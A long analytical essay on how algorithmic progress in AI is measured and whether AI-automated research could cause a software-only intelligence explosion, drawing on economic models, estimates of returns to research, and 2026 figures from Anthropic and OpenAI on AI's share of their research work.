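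The recipes alone improved 1.24-fold a year, less than the roughly 1.6-fold of the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contributors also kept the text fixed but tuned their methods much harder. Recipes and data together improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold over that period. Patel and Han consider them mostly independent because simply adding the two effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores, but the 15-fold joint gain suggests a good deal of overlap.

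The choice of training data may matter less in large models, because they can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm, while small models have limited capacity and need carefully chosen text. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because that material is little help on tests in everyday English prose.

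Distillation always biases the total upwards, because the student's compute leaves out the teacher's. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Someone who treated the two as independent runs would infer a gain of more than 30-fold. Synthetic data has the same effect if nobody counts the compute used to generate it.

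Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6-fold without distilled models and 5-fold with them. This small difference is only mildly reassuring, since developers often don't reveal whether a model is distilled. For example, Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI may have partly distilled o3, a leading model of its time, from GPT-4.5.

### Post-training, long answers and tuned scores

Public compute estimates cover pre-training (the long main run on text) much better than post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow). This can bias a comparison in either direction. For example, a later model might appear to use the same compute as an earlier one but perform as if it had used ten times as much. If its developer used the same amount again on reinforcement learning, the later run was really twice as large and the multiplier is 5. But an estimate from pre-training alone can understate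 progress because it omits what developers have learned about post-training. Earlier work that Ho cites estimates that individual post-training techniques are each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Comparing the two base models before post-training, and then the finished models with all their compute included, would show how much each stage contributed.

Reasoning models also use more compute per answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first of these models gained about as much on hard science and mathematics questions as tenfold training compute would have given. An equal-compute comparison counts all of this gain as algorithmic progress, even though each answer takes more compute. If a comparison over two years gives a total factor of 100 and reasoning accounts for a factor of 10, removing that factor lowers the annual rate from 10-fold to 3.2-fold.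 Whether to remove it depends on the question, since a model has to learn in training to use a long chain of reasoning. Testing both models with the same number of tokens per answer shows how much of the lead comes from longer answers.

Developers can also train models to score highly on well-known benchmarks without making them much better at anything else, which inflates the later model's score. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications with benchmarks that none of them report. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones. That is less than three months of progress at the frontier, and about one in five random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least as large. An error of 0.12 would still matter in a comparison over a single year, because it would look like a twofold saving in compute. Over five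 years, it would add only about 15 per cent to the annual rate. Using benchmarks released after both models have finished training avoids most of the problem.

### Differences between developers

The 2024 paper assumed that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill objected in 2025 that this assumption could badly distort the estimate, because how much compute a developer uses may depend on how good its methods are.

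If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the effect of their skill to compute, so s comes out too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If developers with weak methods compensate by using more compute, extra compute seems to achieve very little, and both errors are reversed. Ho accepts the criticism and says that growth could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

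Over short periods, differences between developers can overwhelm any real trend. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance from about a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were a month of progress, the annual rate would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. More likely, OpenAI had better methods than xAI all along. Pairing runs by the same developer removes most of this error. If the runs come from several developers, an analyst can leave out one developer at a time and check whether the estimate stays about the same.

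### When a better method needs a bigger run

All these calculations assume that a new method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is false for some of the most important improvements.

They first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small Transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones to see how much more compute it then needed. Most parts mattered little. A newer activation function reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05. The most useful parts each reduced it by a factor of almost 2.

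The savings also didn't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once and found a combined saving of only 1.33-fold, when it should have been 3.43-fold. They suggest that an old part works worse in a modern design than it did among parts of its own age, which makes each replacement look more valuable than it was. All the changes they tested saved less than 10-fold in total. Adding other papers' estimates for changes they hadn't tested kept the total under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

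Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared whole designs at different scales. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the usual design for language models was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. They trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured the compute each needed to reach the same loss. At a loss of 5.3, which a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much. At a loss of 4.4, which a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 26 times as much. The Transformer's compute advantage was thus about four times as large in runs about thirty times as large.

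By contrast, a 2017-style Transformer and a modern one improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The other change whose benefit depended strongly on scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Influential advice from OpenAI in 2020 had favoured larger models, but DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed that data should grow as fast as model size. Following the earlier advice wasted more compute in larger runs.

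Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their estimate of the frontier in 2025. At that scale, an LSTM would need 21,400 times as much compute as a modern design. The change from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10, and everything else for about 2.5. For 2012 to 2023 alone, the gain is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues thus reproduce much of the progress that others had measured, but they attribute it mainly to two changes whose benefit increased with the size of the run.

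The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates the curve over a further factor of two million in compute. A later version of the paper puts the gain by 2023 at 3,360-fold. It also tests the effect of changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, while holding the curves' values at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The gain then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, this is a narrower range of about 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold per year.

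A more basic doubt is that a better-tuned LSTM might not fall behind so quickly, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs. Even 2 × 10^23 FLOP is well below the real frontier, since GPT-4 took a hundred times as much in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also took the effect of better data from other papers rather than testing it themselves.

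### How hardware growth passes for algorithmic progress

If the gap between two methods widens with scale, buying more chips can look like inventing better methods, even to an analyst who counts every operation correctly. In the later version's fits, the reducible part of a model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. Dividing by C gives

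advantage of the Transformer ∝ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Suppose developers invent nothing for a year and train the same design with 4.2 times as much compute, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for the frontier. The advantage then grows by a factor of 4.2^0.39, or 1.75. An analyst who measures efficiency against the LSTM would report 1.75-fold algorithmic progress that year, even though only the hardware had changed.

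The same year would show almost no progress if measured against an early Transformer with similar scaling. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to dense Transformers because the models are always about twice as efficient. Both results are correct, but the 63 per cent annual growth would stop if compute stopped growing.

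The same thing can happen with the points formula. Suppose that tenfold compute is worth 10 points with an old method and 12 with a new one, and that the new method leads by 6 points at 10^24 FLOP and therefore by 8 at 10^25. An analyst who compares the methods at 10^24 FLOP one year and at 10^25 the next would get multipliers of 4.0 and 6.3, and conclude that the new method had become 1.6 times as efficient.

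Keeping the level of compute the same from year to year prevents this mistake. Repeating the comparison at several levels shows whether the lead grows with scale. When the lines aren't parallel, the estimate also depends on which method's performance is the target. At 10^24 FLOP in this example, the old method would need 4.0 times the compute to match the new one, but the new method would reduce the compute needed to match the old one by a factor of only 10^(6/12), or 3.2.

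Existing data include too few frontier models at widely different amounts of compute to test for scale dependence, so Ho and colleagues left the question to later work. The largest runs in their data, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, improved unusually fast, by 1.2 units a year, but that figure comes from only three models.

In his post for Epoch AI, Ho doubts that scale explains everything. He points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. A controlled test would need runs far larger than those of Patel and Han, who list scale as one reason their estimate of 1.57-fold a year is so much lower than the 2024 paper's 3-fold. Both estimates could be right, the lower one for runs of 10^19 FLOP and the higher one for much larger runs.

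## How software-only acceleration differs from software progress

Even an exact figure for the rate of software progress, such as threefold a year, would not answer the hinge question about software, because a steady rate is not acceleration. Evidence that the rate had risen would not be enough either, because "software-only" is a claim about what caused the rise. Developers have been hiring researchers and buying chips for experiments very quickly, and either could raise the rate without any help from AI.

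### How research turns into software progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let R be research input, the combined effort of researchers and the computing power they use. Then

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

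The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doing twice as much research at the same time yields less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so a large β means each improvement greatly increases the research needed for the next one. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress takes ever more research.

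If R grows at a steady rate, A eventually does too. For its growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. This gives

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, where r = λ / β

The number r is the returns to research. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The growth rates in the formula are continuous, so with yearly factors r becomes an exponent. If research input grows 2.5-fold a year and r is 1.2, software efficiency grows each year by a factor of

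2.5^1.2 ≈ 3.0

That rate matches the central estimate for language models in the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, but no AI system has done any research in this example. Progress doesn't accelerate either, because the rate stays at threefold as long as research input keeps growing at the same pace.

Much of that progress may depend on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research input as an average of the growth of its parts, weighted by developers' spending on each. Suppose a developer spends equally on researchers and experiment compute, and each year doubles the researchers and multiplies the compute by 3.1. Research input then grows by √(2 × 3.1), or about 2.5-fold a year. If the developer stops buying chips but keeps hiring at the same pace, input grows only 1.4-fold a year, and software progress eventually falls to 1.5-fold a year. So about three fifths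 of the original progress, on a logarithmic scale, came from new chips. The growth rates in this example are close to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, which put growth at two- to threefold a year for staff at leading developers and about 3.3-fold for the world's stock of AI chips.

The rate of software progress can rise for the same reason. If developers raised more money and used it to grow research input 4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, software progress would speed up from 3-fold to 5.3-fold a year. This acceleration would not be software-only if the money went on chips.

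### Freezing the hardware

Researchers isolate the effect of software by imagining that the stock of chips stops growing and AI takes over the research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI could then improve its own software fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that AI progress speeds up. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

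The model shows when this happens. With a fixed stock of chips, a developer that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With no duplicated work (λ = 1), an r of 1.2 makes each doubling 11 per cent shorter than the last, while an r of 0.8 makes it 19 per cent longer.

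Software progress can speed up greatly even when r is below 1, because automation may raise research input abruptly. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine a company that replaces every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Because experiment compute stays fixed, they expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32.

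They also assume that software efficiency has lately been doubling every three months, so the first doubling after automation would take about 11 days. With their middle values for duplicated work and the importance of compute, their formula implies that a thousandfold improvement would take a little over three months if r stayed at 1.2 and just under five months if it stayed at 0.8. At 0.8, software progress would take about four years to slow to its old pace. The size of the initial jump therefore affects the time to a thousandfold improvement far more than whether r is above or below 1.

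Software-only acceleration therefore doesn't require r to be above 1. The threshold decides only whether the rise in the rate sustains itself or fades.

With r above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so A becomes infinite on a definite date. Real software can't improve forever, because no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient after automation before reaching a limit, and they assume that r falls steadily to zero as training approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is a factor of 10^10 away, r drops below 1 once training is about 50 times as efficient.

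Their simulations give a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. They warn against trusting the exact numbers.

### Estimates of r

In principle r is easy to measure, since it is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with earlier ones. The lowest comes from a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Two others come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

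| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All but one of the ranges include 1. The exception is questionable because research input is hard to count. Ho and Whitfill point out that counts of published papers miss ideas from other fields and from universities. If input grew faster than the count, the estimate of r is too high.

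Most of these values also come from periods when hardware was growing, so they don't directly give the r that would apply after a freeze. Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this. They start from 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, and double it to 2.8 because better training also makes each AI researcher more capable. Post-training improvements raise it to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers may owe some past successes to larger hardware, which let them try ideas that were previously untestable. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect software to become harder to improve by 2030.

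The correction for experiment compute is decisive. In Davidson and Houlden's model, labour has only half the weight in research, so if experiment compute had grown as fast as labour in the past, freezing it should halve r. They reduce r by only a quarter, partly because they think the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model has not really increased. If they had halved r and kept the other adjustments, they would have got about 0.8, which implies a fading boost rather than an explosion.

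Tadepalli objects to another assumption in the standard model, that research depends only on the total amount of labour. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Speeding up research takes both, because gains in efficiency alone would leave research limited by the tasks people still have to do, and gains in capability alone would spread the same chips over more tasks.

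Capability and efficiency therefore each have their own returns, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimate for capability is 3.45, which he derives from the length of tasks that AI can complete. His central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, the value in the table. He bases it mainly on the falling cost of running models, since that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support.

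Both values exceed 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, as it is in 80 per cent of the simulations. Whether a simulation produces an explosion depends heavily on how fast efficiency is assumed to have been improving. No simulations with rates in the slowest fifth produce one, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do. A large part of the disagreement about an explosion therefore comes from the disagreement between 3-fold and 10-fold estimates of algorithmic progress.

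### When labour has to wait for compute

Tadepalli's model includes the chips that run AI researchers but leaves out the chips for their experiments. How much the experiment chips matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a developer can make up for a shortage of chips with more labour. They are complements if σ is below 1, in which case extra labour adds little without extra chips.

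Economists usually write this as

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is experiment compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then increases labour a thousandfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research input grows 266-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula turns into K^γ × L^(1−γ), it grows 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of further labour would bring it above 2.

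Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the feedback loop. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be greater than 1, which is the familiar condition. When σ is 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must be greater than 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. When σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

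They then estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and compute are substitutes, developers should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. The developers did, and the resulting estimate of 2.58 would mean that compute is not much of a bottleneck.

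But a researcher in 2024 needed more compute than one in 2014 to learn anything about a frontier model, because the models had grown. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured experiment compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Such experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

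The data are too weak to show which of the two versions is right, with only 27 observations, one for each developer and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of possible frontier experiments constant, even though that is the input whose effect they want to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. Definitions may explain some of the 27-fold gap between the two ratios, but such a large gap for a single year makes it hard to be confident that the ratio stayed constant for ten years.

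The first version's result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. A different calculation lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, though they describe their results as similar under every check they tried.

### Improvements that need larger training runs

Hardware can also limit software progress by limiting the size of the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past efficiency gains they could explain to two changes that improve efficiency more in larger runs. Some of what looks like a steady return on research may therefore come from growth in training compute.

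This could reduce r considerably. In the earlier example, research input grew 2.5-fold a year and software progress was threefold, giving an r of 1.2. If growth in the developer's training runs alone made its methods look 1.75 times as efficient each year, as in the comparison with the LSTM, research would account for only 1.7-fold progress (3 / 1.75), and r would be 0.6.

In his post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that existing estimates of r contain this error and another that works in the opposite direction. Many assume threefold software progress a year, but he thinks it is closer to tenfold. If research input grew no faster than previously thought, correcting this would multiply r by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Ho does not know which error is larger.

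Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Let T be training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a developer with fixed hardware could discover better methods but gain nothing from them until it had bigger clusters.

They also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed budget, as university groups already do to some extent. History can't show how well this would work, because no leading developer has had to try it.

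### Arguments for and against an explosion

Eth and Davidson argue that a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. Better algorithms reduce the compute each run needs, so the same cluster can repeat last year's experiments in a fraction of the time. With more labour, researchers can also design experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews by the AI 2027 team in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of their compute they would work only 40 per cent more slowly. If that is right, compute has a weight of only about 0.2 in research, and abundant labour could achieve a lot without new chips.

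Progress through data might need even less hardware. Ho suggests that AI could perhaps drive an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and graders that a model practises on. This is plausible because developers already put a lot of human work into these environments.

Erdil's argument from the compute behind past breakthroughs is stronger if small experiments are unreliable, and there is some evidence that they are. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Reinforcement learning from human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu add that better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments. The same improvements go into the frontier model, so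 an experiment of comparable scale still takes the same share of the cluster.

A possible answer is that AI researchers could get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If they could rely on runs a thousandth of the size, they could do a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model this is a one-time gain, which wouldn't change whether an explosion occurs unless the predictions kept improving.

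Another reason for doubt is that AI may be very good at speeding up code, where it can check the result in minutes, and much worse at inventing architectures, where a check takes a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts. If two parts of the training process each use half the compute and AI improves only one of them, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have limited room to improve. Utilisation, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent.

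Davidson and Houlden expect a software explosion to improve algorithms by several factors of ten. They report that Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last beyond a tenfold improvement. Ho leans towards the sceptics because he thinks compute bottlenecks are probably strong, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in one year. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, very roughly, that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

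The case for a temporary boost is much stronger than the case for an explosion, because a boost requires only that AI adds a lot of useful research labour before compute becomes the limit. An explosion requires r to stay above 1 while hardware is frozen. Published estimates of r are mostly close to 1, and they come from a period when hardware was growing fast.

### What happens if experiment compute stops growing

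The two sides make similar predictions as long as developers keep adding chips, because a rising rate of software progress could then come from hardware, AI or both. Their predictions differ if experiment compute stops growing. Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when this happens, training compute and research staff also stop growing, and no work is duplicated. The research model then gives the following yearly improvement in software efficiency.

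| Year after the freeze | No help from AI, r = 1.2 | AI doubles research input, then compute caps it, r = 1.2 | AI does the research, r = 0.8 | AI does the research, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 2 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 3 | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 4 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 23-fold |

Without AI, software progress slows at once, because the same amount of research yields less as ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute caps research input at twice its old level, as a σ of 0.5 implied in the earlier example, progress jumps and then slows almost as quickly. In the two columns where AI does the research, its contribution starts at the level of the human researchers it replaces and grows in proportion to software efficiency. A larger starting contribution would raise the first-year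 figures in both columns.

A single year of data would therefore be misleading. In the first year, the capped boost is slightly stronger than the true explosion (3.5-fold against 3.4-fold), and no existing method could measure the difference. By the third year, the explosion is about five times as fast as the capped boost.

The comparison is clean only if training compute also stops growing. If a developer held experiment compute constant but kept training larger models, methods that work better at scale would keep producing apparent software progress. The rate would then fall more slowly than in the first column, even if AI had contributed nothing.

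## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

No leading developer has frozen its experiment compute, so the evidence comes from years in which compute and AI assistance grew together. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published many measurements of their own research. Most describe how much work AI does, and only a few bear on whether AI systems are improving faster because of that work.

### AI-written changes to training code

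AI has already shortened frontier training runs, though only slightly. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then build on the best ones. Google used it to improve kernels, the small routines that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip, and it found a better way to break up large matrix multiplications. This made the kernels 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

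The second figure is so much smaller because those kernels took up only a small part of the run. Suppose a piece of code takes a share p of the running time and becomes s times as fast. As a fraction of the old running time, the new one is

1 − p + p/s

With s = 1.23, a saving of 1 per cent means that p was about 5 per cent, so even infinitely fast kernels would have saved Google only about 5 per cent of its training time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. On a 66-day run like the one calculated for Llama 3.1 405B, AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving comes to about 16 hours.

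Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that produces much larger numbers. The company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

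In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading these as real-world training speed-ups, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that can become 52 times as fast with the same arithmetic must have been using less than 2 per cent of the chip's peak speed. Some code around a frontier run may be that inefficient, but the main training loop isn't.

The table applies both of Claude's results to parts of a 66-day run.

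| Share of the run taken up by the code | Run length if the code becomes 3 times as fast | Run length if it becomes 52 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.8 days | 62.8 days |
| 25% | 55 days | 49.8 days |
| 50% | 44 days | 33.6 days |

Increasing the speed-up from 3-fold to 52-fold saves one more day if the code takes up 5 per cent of the run. A 52-fold speed-up would have to apply to more than three quarters of the run to meet the threshold in *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*.

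Comparing models is more useful than looking at either number alone, because every model gets the same task. Claude clearly became much better at speeding up code within a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that in recent system cards (the documents developers publish with new models), AI usually beats people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but has low pass rates on complex debugging.

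### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned an engineer to that for so long, so the time saved is mostly hypothetical.

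According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

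Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It is a clear sign of delegation, but the index measures who does the work, so it could reach 100 per cent without research going any faster if agents took as long as the people they replaced. Anthropic's own models also produced the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records.

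Counting agents is even less informative. About 30,000 were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If they worked round the clock, they would complete 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. If each shift equalled a researcher's day of work, AI progress would have become unrecognisable within weeks.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

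The agents still needed a lot of help. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half required someone to step in at least once. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, so these figures are approximate. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. Agents were most clearly useful for troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

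Spending has grown faster than any other measure of activity. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million over a working year. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

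Spending can double without the amount of work doubling, since a more expensive model raises the bill for the same number of tokens. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher spent about $150 a day in June and into July, rising steeply to about $600 by late August. His best guess is that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the monthly doubling reflects the arrival of one model. Extending it would soon give absurd results, since twelve more doublings would bring the median researcher's spending to almost $2.5 million a day.

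### How much faster researchers work

Forecasts depend on research uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research compared with the same researchers and compute without it. Developers have mostly measured something narrower by asking their staff how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, respondents put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

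People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The slowdown is out of date because the AI of early 2025 was much weaker, but people may still misjudge the effect. A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might deny it to them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report, also objects that staff surveys are an unreliable measure of speedup. It criticises the report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

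Anthropic has also let Claude agents do a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap between a poor and an ideal result they closed. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. This is real research, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

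Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and had Claude models suggest an alternative. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments where the researcher's choice had been good, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude could often catch a mistake, but a researcher who always followed its advice would also have abandoned many good ideas.

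### The pace of AI progress

If AI were substantially speeding up AI research, AI systems should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) rescales a measure that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, setting GPT-5 at 150 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, so the best score was still rising by about 15 points a year.

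The change of pace came too early for AI assistance to explain it. In 2024 Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, and coding agents of the current kind didn't exist. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which developers were then scaling up from almost nothing. Agent use grew steeply in 2026, but the index's growth has not accelerated a second time.

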